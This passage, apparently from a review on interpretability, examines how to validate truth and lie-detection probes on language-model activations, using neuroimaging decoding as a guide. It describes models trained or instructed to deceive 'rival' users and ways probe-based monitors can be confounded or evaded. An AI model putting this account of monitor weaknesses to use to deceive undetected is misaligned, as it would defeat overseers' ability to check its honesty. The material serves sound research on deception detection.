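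A researcher can balance existing data by discarding some of it. *Confounds in neuroimaging* illustrates the drawback with a study that predicts people's strength from their brain scans. Men are stronger on average, so matching men and women on strength would discard many of the strongest and weakest people, leaving less data and a narrower range of strength. Balancing truth against plausibility would be even worse, because most true statements are plausible and the researcher could keep only as many plausible truths as there are implausible ones.

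Researchers can also subtract the confound's effect. For each voxel, they fit a regression that predicts activity from the confound, then give the decoder only what the regression leaves unexplained. *Family lexicon* does this for the length of names volunteers saw in the scanner, fitting the regression on the training data alone. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* predicts sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size and age. Fitting the regression on the training data alone gave a better estimate of performance on new samples than using all the data. Results were mixed when the confounds differed between datasets.

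Even a well-fitted regression can remove too much. Suppose an activation entry depends only on truth, so that $h = \tau y$, and the confound $c$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with truth. If $y$ and $c$ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the regression of $h$ on $c$ has a slope of $\tau\rho$, which leaves

$$h - \tau\rho c = \tau\,(y - \rho c), \qquad \text{with variance } \tau^2(1-\rho^2).$$

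When $\rho = 0.9$, the regression removes 81% of the variance in a signal that was entirely about truth, and when $\rho = 1$ it removes all of it. A linear regression can also remove too little, because it misses any nonlinear trace of the confound, which a more powerful probe may still use.

### One brain, many targets

A decoder can also predict a target because that target resembles something else. *Does the brain represent words?* (Gauthier and Ivanova, 2018) used scans of people reading 384 sentences. An earlier study had decoded "linguistic meaning" from these scans by predicting a vector for each sentence, built from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors.

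Gauthier and Ivanova repeated the analysis with GloVe and with six neural networks trained for other tasks. One translated English into French, another matched captions to images, and a third judged the sentiment of a text. For each network, they fitted a linear decoder that predicted the network's vector for a sentence from the reader's brain activity. They then ranked all 384 sentences by how close their actual vectors were to the prediction. Guessing would rank the sentence the person had read at about 192 on average.

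The decoders beat chance for GloVe and for five of the six networks, failing only for the sentiment network. The best average rank was about 100, and three networks matched GloVe. The successful networks included ones trained to translate into French and to match captions to images, but this does not show that the readers were doing those tasks. The networks' vectors partly predict one another, so the decoders could have relied on what the vectors share. Gauthier and Ivanova conclude that decoding studies of this kind do not settle what task the brain is solving or how it solves it.

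### Early truth probes and the word "not"

Truth probes had trouble with confounds early on. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on activations for statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested each on a topic it had not seen. The probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this using layers 52, 56 and 60 of the 60-layer LLaMA 30B, then added "not" to the statements.

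| Topic | Accuracy on plain statements | On negated statements | On negated statements, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

About half the negated statements were true, so chance was about 50%. Five of the six scores in the middle range of the experiment, where the probes had seen no negations, were below that. A probe that responded only to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together would make this kind of mistake, because it would label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true.

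For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained their probes on the negated statements from the other topic and on the plain versions of the statements they were testing. They expected this to help, but it may also have hurt, since a probe can wrongly give a negated statement the same label as the original. The middle column doesn't have this problem, and its scores are worse. Later results are more encouraging, including those from the middle-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues.

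Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that uses no truth labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes pairs made up of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. It looks for a probe $p$ that minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when either probability is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement. The hope is that truth is the property that best fits this pattern.

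But a probe that gives every plain statement a 1 and every negated one a 0 also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by standardising the activations for plain and negated statements separately, so that the two groups have the same mean and spread. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but their probes still usually learned to detect negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones. Accuracy across their runs was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score for this method.

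Better standardisation might fix that failure, but many other properties fit the pattern too. Let $P$ be any property of a statement $x$, such as being widely believed. The probability that $x$ is true and has $P$, and the probability that $x$ is false or lacks $P$, add up to 1. A probe for "true and widely believed" can therefore satisfy the first term just as well as a probe for truth. Later in 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues concluded more generally that such unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which is not necessarily knowledge.

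### The rivals to truth

Labels rule out the crudest of these alternatives, but others agree with truth on nearly every statement in a typical dataset.

| Rival | Why it usually agrees with truth | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible text | People write more true sentences than false ones about simple facts | Surprising facts, convincing falsehoods |
| Common belief | Most people are right about simple facts | Widespread misconceptions |
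| The expected answer | Most prompts call for a truthful answer | Prompts or rewards that call for a lie |
| The output token | Truth often goes with a particular word, such as "yes" | Answer codes that change from trial to trial |

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers can remove every confound, because statements that are safe to label, like Marks and Tegmark's uncontroversial ones, are usually also widely believed and found in textbooks. When labels are wrong, a probe that tracks a confound can even score higher than one that tracks truth. For example, one of the datasets labels as true the statement that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable, but a probe for common belief would match that label.

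### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) provides the most controlled test of these alternative explanations, using a game to separate truth from the expected answer and the output token. The prompt gives the value of an "access flag", which is 0 or 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival, asks for the value and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model replies with one letter, which should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The letters and their meanings change on every trial.

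Each trial has four labels. With the flag at 1 and the code just described, they are:

| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The value of the flag | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The value the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the letter it should give is alphabetically first (0) or second (1) of the two | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The value the model does report | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

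Changing the code makes the token almost uncorrelated with the action. But on ally trials, truth and action are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A researcher who has only examples of honest behaviour might fit a truth probe on ally trials. An action probe fitted on those trials would use the same activations and the same labels, so it would have the same weights.

The two interpretations differ only on rival trials, where the action is always the opposite of the truth. Take any two rival trials, one with the flag at 1 and the other with it at 0. If the probe scores the first higher, the pair is in the right order for truth and the wrong order for action. If it scores the second higher, the reverse holds. An AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, so every pair counts towards exactly one of the two AUROCs (a tie counts half towards each), and

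$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{action}} = 1.$$

Jayabahu checked this for 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The result follows from the labels alone, so the check tests only the code. The result helps in interpreting low scores, because a truth score of 0.1 and an action score of 0.9 describe the same probe on the same trials.

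In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model gave a false answer on every rival trial. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations.

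The mixed-fitted probe shows that the flag's value was still linearly decodable. A researcher who saw only the AUROC of 0.006 might conclude instead that training had taught the model to hide the truth or to stop representing it. The ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the action, much as decoders trained on ringed gratings were right about the wedges once the labels had shifted by 90 degrees. But this probe may track the answer the model should give rather than the one it does give. This test cannot separate the two, because the model did what it should on every rival trial.

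Four other trained models that lied to rivals almost every time gave the same result, with ally-fitted scores between 0.000 and 0.056. But a Llama model and a Mistral model had learned to give rivals the same value on every trial, which was false about half the time because the flag was 1 about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Perfect aliasing doesn't determine what a probe finds, and here different probes had found different things. The layer also mattered, since in four of the models whose final-layer probes reversed, ally-fitted probes from earlier layers scored 1.000.

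### Refitting the probe for every prompt

Researchers who want to compare what a probe finds under different prompts or at different stages of training can fit a new probe for each condition, or fit one probe and freeze it. Jayabahu tried both on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had no special training but was instructed to deceive rivals. The instruction had 15 wordings, and the model's answer in this version was either 0 or 1.

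A single probe, fitted under one wording and frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials for the other 14 wordings. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which by itself would look as though some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. The gap was largest for one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so ordinary validation could not have shown which to trust.

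How often the model lied did not explain the refitted scores either. Two wordings led it to deceive rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. A refitted score can change because the activations changed or because refitting produced a different direction. Freezing the probe rules out the second cause, but a frozen probe can fail where refitted ones succeed. In another experiment, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 on a new version of the task, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores.

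### How far the aliasing result goes

The mixed-fitted probe had two advantages besides labels that disagreed. It was trained on about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted probe, and some of these were rival trials like those in the test. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data. We therefore know from the 1.000 score that the flag's value was decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating truth from action.

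The more serious limit is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a copy that the model has carried forward. That would tell us little about whether models represent the truth of facts they have to work out or recall. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. On a Gemma model told to deceive, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated value by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model in this version reliably lied to rivals while answering allies truthfully, so the main experiment's near-zero scores have not been reproduced with inferred values.

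The game also has one-word answers. Mixed fitting needs labelled examples of deception, which someone building a monitor for a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

### Fit and test where the candidates disagree

The remedy is to include examples on which truth and its confounds have different values. Testing an existing probe on these examples shows what it has learned to detect. Training a new probe on them shows whether truth can be decoded separately from the confound, but the new probe's success does not validate the old one. Lennart Bürger and colleagues did something similar with negation in 2024. According to Jayabahu, they found that a direction learned from plain statements mixes truth with a component that depends on whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

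Researchers need to report a probe's accuracy separately on the statements where plausibility and truth disagree. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 test statements. A probe that detects only plausibility is 90% accurate overall, like the probe that detected the word "officially", but it gets the other 100 statements wrong, while a probe that detects truth gets them right too. Overall accuracy hides this difference because the disagreements are only a tenth of the test.

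There must be enough disagreements to measure, and a researcher can sometimes work this out before fitting anything. Some deception probes learn to distinguish trials on which the model received an instruction to be honest from trials on which it received one to deceive. The researcher hopes that they detect lying, but they might detect the instruction. If the two instructions are equally common, and every trial is one on which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the two labels agree on a proportion

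$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

of trials, where $d$ is how often the model lies under each instruction. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, Llama lied on 11.8% of honest trials and 68.8% of deceptive ones, which gives $\gamma = 0.785$. Gemma obeyed both instructions every time, so $\gamma$ was 1, and no analysis of those trials could separate lying from the instruction. If a test needs at least 25 disagreements, it takes about 500 trials when $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99. An obedient model makes the experiment harder.

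This approach can rule out only the confounds that the researcher thought to vary. Some are easy to vary, such as the letter that stands for an answer. Common belief is much harder to separate from truth, because this requires statements that most people get wrong but the researcher can label with confidence. The model must also have had a chance to learn the correct answers.

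## Transfer to new datasets

A score on held-out data measures how well a probe works on new statements from the same source. To find out whether it also works on other sources, a researcher can test the probe on a different dataset without refitting it. Mishra and colleagues, for example, fitted probes on textbook prose and tested them on casual internet posts. Neuroscientists call this method cross-decoding and use it to argue that a brain area encodes something in an abstract form.

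### Cross-decoding in the brain

In *Multivariate cross-classification*, Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) describe a decoder that learns to tell an apple from a banana using brain activity recorded while a person looks at them. The experimenters then test it on activity recorded while the person touches them. If it still works, they conclude that the brain area responds similarly to each fruit whether the person sees it or feels it. Other studies test transfer from one language to another, or from seeing to imagining. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* fits decoders on activity from the planning phase of some trials and tests them on activity from the execution phase of other trials with different stimuli.

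For *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023) scanned 23 people with fMRI while they viewed 48 objects, each as a colour photograph, a detailed line drawing and a rough sketch. For every pair of objects, they fitted a classifier on one style and tested whether it could tell the same two objects apart in another. Accuracy was above chance for every combination of styles, both in early visual cortex and in a later area that responds selectively to objects. But in both areas, it was lower between styles than within one. Singer and colleagues therefore call the code tolerant of a change in style but not invariant to it.

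This does not yet show that early visual cortex encodes what an object is. The artist worked from the photographs, and there was only one picture of each object in each style, so a decoder could transfer by detecting an outline that the pictures share. Singer and colleagues measured the visual similarity of the pictures using an early layer of an image-recognition network. The similarities among the photographs correlated at 0.79 with those among the drawings and at 0.41 with those among the sketches.

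### Misleading successes and failures

A decoder can transfer between settings by detecting a confound present in both. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of an object that draws more attention than another whether a person sees it or hears it. A decoder that detects only attention would work across the two senses.

A decoder's failure to transfer is no easier to interpret than its success. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Dinstein and colleagues scanned people making and watching the hand movements of rock, paper, scissors. In one part of the parietal cortex, separate decoders could identify which movement a person made and which they saw, but neither decoder worked on the other kind of trial. The region carried information about the movement in both cases but in different formats, perhaps because separate sets of neurons, mixed together in the same voxels, were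 active in each case. Two years later, Oosterhof and colleagues found transfer between making and watching actions in that region. They had chosen voxels along the folded surface of the cortex, which may explain the different results.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. In another experiment by Oosterhof's group, decoders fitted on imagined hand actions worked on real ones, but not the other way around. Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions, so that nobody can pick the better one.

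*Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (Soto and Narasiwodeyar, 2023) shows that cross-decoding can suggest an abstract code where none exists. Most neurons in V1 respond to a particular tilt at a particular place, so changing the tilt changes which neurons signal a given position. Five people viewed gratings with four tilts in four positions. In every person, decoders trained to tell two positions apart at one tilt also worked at the other three. By the usual reasoning, this would mean that V1 encodes position independently of tilt, which is known to be wrong. The decoders probably worked across tilts because a voxel adds up the activity of many neurons, and the total can stay the same while the active neurons change.

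Their remedy is to also test for differences between the settings. Comparing accuracies revealed none, but comparing the full distributions of the decoder's scores revealed differences in 17 of 20 analyses.

Comparing the scores is worthwhile for language models too, even though they have no voxels. If a change of dataset raised every score by the same large amount, a fixed threshold would become useless even though the AUROC stayed the same.

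### From one topic to another

Marks and Tegmark designed their truth datasets to test transfer. Each dataset covers one topic and uses one sentence template, with statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In three sizes of Llama 2, they fitted probes on one or two datasets at a time and tested them on all the others. A transfer matrix is a table of such results, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

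Probes transferred better in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, every kind of probe transferred well from number comparisons to translations, the case Garg examined. Fitting probes on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, rather than on "larger than" statements alone, raised average accuracy on the other datasets, even though few of them involve numbers.

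They also used transfer to test whether plausibility could explain the truth probes' results. They fitted probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These plausibility probes did well on plain translations, where a statement's truth and its probability under the 70-billion-parameter model correlate at 0.95. But the correlation is −0.89 for negated translations and −0.63 for negated city statements, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. On datasets with such negative correlations, the plausibility probes did worse than chance. Plausibility alone therefore doesn't explain why the truth probes transferred better.

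### The second dimension

Negation was the most puzzling failure of transfer. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that it involves two directions, which Poulis and colleagues later measured at every layer. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The idea is roughly that

$$h \approx \mu_s + y\,t_G + y s\,t_P,$$

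where $\mu_s$ is the average activation for that kind of statement. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ separates them too, but with the labels swapped in negated statements.

In the city statements, $ys$ is $+1$ when the city is in the named country, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and $-1$ when it is not. So $t_P$ behaves like a feature that Marks and Tegmark suggested, the "close association" between two names.

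A difference-of-means probe fitted on plain statements has the direction $\theta = 2(t_G + t_P)$. Among negated statements, the true ones differ from the false ones by $2(t_G - t_P)$ on average, so the gap between their scores is

$$\theta \cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 4\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right).$$

The probe transfers to negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, gets them backwards if $t_P$ is longer, and does no better than chance if the two are equally long. Fitting the probe on equal numbers of plain and negated statements makes $t_P$ cancel, leaving $\theta = 2t_G$.

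This fits the reversed scores that Poulis and colleagues found in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes only one stage of the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The direction that separated true from false plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it.

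### Many datasets at once

Also in 2024, Junteng Liu and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale. According to Ying and colleagues, the accuracy of a probe fitted on a single dataset fell by about 25% on new datasets, but probes fitted on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

Another comparison that year fitted probes with eight methods on 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat. It measured each probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a share of the best accuracy any probe reached there. From layer 13 on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the best accuracy, and the best probe, a difference of means, recovered about 93% on average. The version of that probe corrected for covariance did better on its own dataset and worse on others, as expected for a correction tuned to the training data. However, this measure can make weak probes look good, since guessing recovers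 81% of the best accuracy on a dataset where that best is 62%.

### How to read a transfer matrix

An invented example shows which entries of a transfer matrix matter. Suppose a model's activations shift by 1 unit along one direction when a statement is true and by −1 when it is false. They also shift by 1.5 units along a second direction when the statement is familiar and by −1.5 when it is not. Every direction also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

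There are four datasets:

- In Cities and Companies, the true statements are familiar and the false ones are not.
- In Misconceptions, the false statements are popular myths and the true ones are little known.
- In Prompted, all the statements are equally familiar, but they appear inside a longer prompt that makes the model encode truth along a third direction, with shifts of 1.5 units.

With plenty of data, difference-of-means probes would have these AUROCs:

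| Fitted on | Cities | Companies | Misconceptions | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Companies | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Misconceptions | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Prompted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Cities and Misconceptions | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Cities, Misconceptions and Prompted | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Papers tend to highlight results like the 0.99 from Cities to Companies, but this score would be nearly as high if the model encoded only familiarity. The 0.16 from Cities to Misconceptions shows that familiarity is a confound. The probe fitted on both datasets gets 0.92 on each, and also on Companies, which it has never seen. That probe would be at chance if the model encoded only familiarity, so the 0.16 does not mean that the model fails to encode truth.

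In the Prompted column, probes trained on the other datasets score 0.50, while the probe trained on Prompted itself scores 0.98, so the signal is there in a different format. If the Prompted probe had also scored 0.50, there would be no sign of a linear signal.

The bottom row is the easiest to misread because one direction works on every dataset, even though Prompted shares no signal with the others. Fitting on all the data has added two unrelated directions together. To test whether a dataset shares a signal with the rest, the researcher has to leave it out of the fitting. The row above does this for Prompted, where the score is 0.50.

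### Harder tasks and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues filled in a real matrix using nine tasks. Some concern simple facts about cities, some require counting, and some involve arithmetic with one, two or three operations. One counting task, for example, uses statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five.

At layer 25, a probe fitted on one-step sums transferred surprisingly well to the simple city statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96. But probes fitted on simple city statements did much worse on counting with longer lists. So did a probe fitted on lists of two cities, where the model can avoid counting by checking that both cities are in the country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted on lists of five scored 0.82. As in the Prompted column, much of the signal was present, but the two-city probe did not detect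 it. On three-step sums, even a probe fitted on that task scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, so there was little signal for any other linear probe to detect. Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out that length contributed to these failures.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it turned the probes for simple city statements almost at right angles to those fitted without the question. Probes fitted without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested with it. However, the question improved transfer from sums to simple city statements. Probes fitted on one-step sums now averaged 1.0, and those fitted on two-step sums, which had transferred poorly before, averaged 0.96.

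Poulis and colleagues suggest that the question aligns the truth directions for different tasks. But a probe placed after "Answer:", where the model is about to reply, might instead detect the coming "yes" or "no", which the two tasks share. Two of their control experiments fit this possibility. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" brought the direction back close to the original, and replacing the question with a meaningless sentence while keeping "Answer:" did not improve transfer in the same way. Neither result rules out their explanation. A prompt that changed the answer code from trial to trial, as in Jayabahu's game, could distinguish between the two.

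### A spectrum of directions

Ying and colleagues argue that researchers who find one general truth direction and those who find many narrow ones can both be right. They studied five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted on any one type transferred well to the others but not to sycophantic lying. They did equally badly, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. That score fits neither a probe that tracks only literal truth, which should score near 0, nor one that tracks only obedience, which should score near 1.

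A probe fitted on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as a probe fitted on that domain alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that fitting on one domain fails to find them. They are right in the sense that one direction works on all the domains. But the bottom row of the invented matrix shows that such a probe need not have found a signal that the domains share. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be sums of narrower ones.

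A more telling test left sycophancy out of the probes' training data. Probes fitted on four of the ordinary types together scored 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the model's chat version and 0.74 in its base version, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Sycophantic lies therefore share some signal with the ordinary types, and the later training seems to have reduced it.

To find narrow directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Probes fitted to what remained in a single domain still classified that domain's statements accurately, but were near chance on the others. A domain-specific truth direction would produce this result, but so would a quirk of one dataset. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the true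 statements and their false counterparts, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features.

Steering experiments in Llama-3.1-8B provide some evidence that the narrow directions are more than quirks. Steering along them slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones on average, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

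### Predicting transfer from the probes' directions

The angle between two probes' weight vectors can be misleading about whether they detect the same thing. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity was near zero even for probes that transferred almost perfectly, such as from definitions to facts about the world (AUROC 0.99). The activations vary mostly along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions, and a probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores. This weakens the evidence from the right angles that Poulis and colleagues found between prompts, but not the evidence from their transfer scores.

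Ying and colleagues instead use

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $w_A$ is the probe being transferred, $w_B$ is a probe fitted on the test domain, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. Across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit on this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations, $R^2$ was always at least 0.95.

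The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole fraction is the correlation between those scores. Since $w_B$ classifies the test statements almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow its scores will do well too, which makes the result less surprising than it looks. The formula explains why ordinary angles mislead, but we cannot use it to predict transfer to a domain without labels, because fitting $w_B$ requires them, and with labels we could measure the transfer directly.

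### The range of a direction

Successful transfer is evidence that a direction works on a wider range of data than it was fitted on. For example, the direction that Poulis and colleagues fitted on one-step sums at layer 25 also separates true from false in simple statements about cities. Calling it "the truth direction" would imply that it also works across other layers, prompts and tasks, where their results show that transfer can fail.

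The value of a wider range of datasets as evidence about truth depends on how the datasets differ. Ten more topics in which the true statements are also the familiar ones would add less than one dataset of misconceptions. For a lie detector, the datasets have to include the kind of lie it is meant to catch. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of lies may evade even a probe fitted on very diverse data.

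## Whether decodable information is read out

A probe that transfers to many datasets has found a signal the model carries in many situations, but the model may not use it. The fifth of the six claims is that later layers read the signal out, meaning their computations depend on it. The probe is the experimenter's tool and not part of the model, so its success is only indirect evidence about readout. Neuroscientists have argued for years about how strong that evidence is.

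### The decoder's dictum

The inference that Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum is that if an experimenter can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence of what those patterns represent. Neuroscientists rarely explain why it should hold, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for it:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity carries information about them.
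2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, it must be possible to decode it from the pattern, or the pattern would be no use as a code.
3. To represent something is to carry information about it in a format that the rest of the system can use. The retina's activity is not in such a format.
4. A linear classifier resembles a neuron further along, because both add up weighted inputs. Whatever the classifier can extract, the neuron could too.
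5. So information that a linear classifier can decode is in a usable format, and the activity probably represents it.

Step 2 leads from representation to decodability, which is the wrong direction for the dictum. The argument needs step 4 to get back.

Ritchie and colleagues dispute step 4. Neuroscientists already reject the dictum for powerful nonlinear classifiers, because these can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues call such classifiers "informationally greedy" and argue that linear ones are greedy too. A neuron can add up weighted inputs, but the experimenter chooses the classifier's weights to fit the labels, and nothing ensures that any neuron has similar weights. The classifier will use any difference that separates the conditions, and researchers disagree about what that difference is even when decoding tilt from V1.

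Ritchie and colleagues compare decoding studies to work on brain–machine interfaces, in which engineers decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. The engineers need the decoder to work, and do not conclude from its success that the brain decodes its own signals in the same way. Ritchie and colleagues think neuroscientists usually have no better grounds for that conclusion.

Successful decoding can also mislead researchers about the format in which a system stores information. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This works because each form determines the other. For example, the last binary digit is 1 exactly when the last decimal digit is odd. A decoding test for binary digits would therefore succeed on a system that stored only decimal digits.

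### High accuracy in the wrong place

Applying the dictum only to the brain areas where decoding works best does not save it, because a feature can be easier to decode from an area less specialised for it. In *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction in the Human Visual Cortex*, Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers red or green dots rotating clockwise or anticlockwise. Motion decoding was 86% accurate in V1 but 65% accurate in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond selectively to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference in accuracy. A later study found that V1 and its neighbours have an overall response bias for certain directions, which V5/MT+ lacks, and the decoders may have detected this bias.

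Low decoding accuracy can also mislead. Macaque monkeys have several patches of cortex that respond to faces. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared fMRI decoding in these patches with recordings from single neurons. They could decode the angle of a face from fMRI in every patch, but not whose face it was, even in the patches towards the front of the brain, where neurons carry a great deal of information about identity. In one patch, neurons encode both properties, but fMRI revealed only the angle. Dubois and colleagues conclude that neurons with similar preferences for identity are too weakly clustered for fMRI to distinguish one identity from another. In a passage quoted by Discover, they write that successful decoding depends strongly on how the brain arranges the variable in space.

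A truth probe has access to every entry of the activation separately, so weak clustering can't make it miss information. But it can still miss truth if the model represents it at another token position or in a nonlinear form. The V1 result is a more relevant warning for language models, because papers often highlight the layer where a truth probe is most accurate, but later computation may depend more on the signal at another layer.

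### Linking decoding to behaviour

What a person does depends on how their brain reads its own signals, so researchers can use behaviour to test for readout without intervening in the brain. Ritchie and colleagues describe an early example from 2007, in which Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people as they told shapes apart. The shape's category could be decoded from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but it could be decoded from lateral occipital cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, only when they answered correctly. This suggests that only the information in lateral occipital cortex guided the answers, although a lapse of attention could also have weakened the signal there and separately caused the mistake.

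Ritchie and colleagues accept this kind of result as evidence but don't think it is enough. For example, activity in V1 predicts whether a person is seeing a certain visual illusion, but they attribute this to early processing that influences the later stages where the brain determines what the person sees. An area can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't use the information in that area.

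They propose using a psychological model to predict behaviour from the geometry of the activity, meaning how far apart the patterns for different stimuli lie. In one study they cite, volunteers rated how similar pictures of animals and objects were. Where the distances between brain patterns matched these ratings, the patterns varied mainly along one dimension, which seemed to run gradually from animate to inanimate.

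Another version uses the decoder's own boundary. For an activity pattern $x$ and a linear decoder with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the distance to the boundary is

$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Psychologists' models of decisions treat a stimulus near the boundary as ambiguous, and people take longer over ambiguous stimuli. If the brain decides using something like the decoder's boundary, reaction times should be shorter when $d$ is larger.

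Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested this throughout the visual system. They used two sets of fMRI scans, each of 15 people looking at pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task. Other people then sorted the same pictures online as quickly as they could, with 50 people for each distinction, such as animate or inanimate. The researchers fitted a decoder to the small cluster of voxels around each voxel, then checked whether it could classify the pictures and whether a picture's distance from the decoder's boundary predicted reaction time.

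| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first set) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (second set) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

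The share of voxels that passed the second test rose along the pathway from early visual areas to object-recognition areas. In prefrontal cortex, animacy was decodable, but distance did not predict reaction time.

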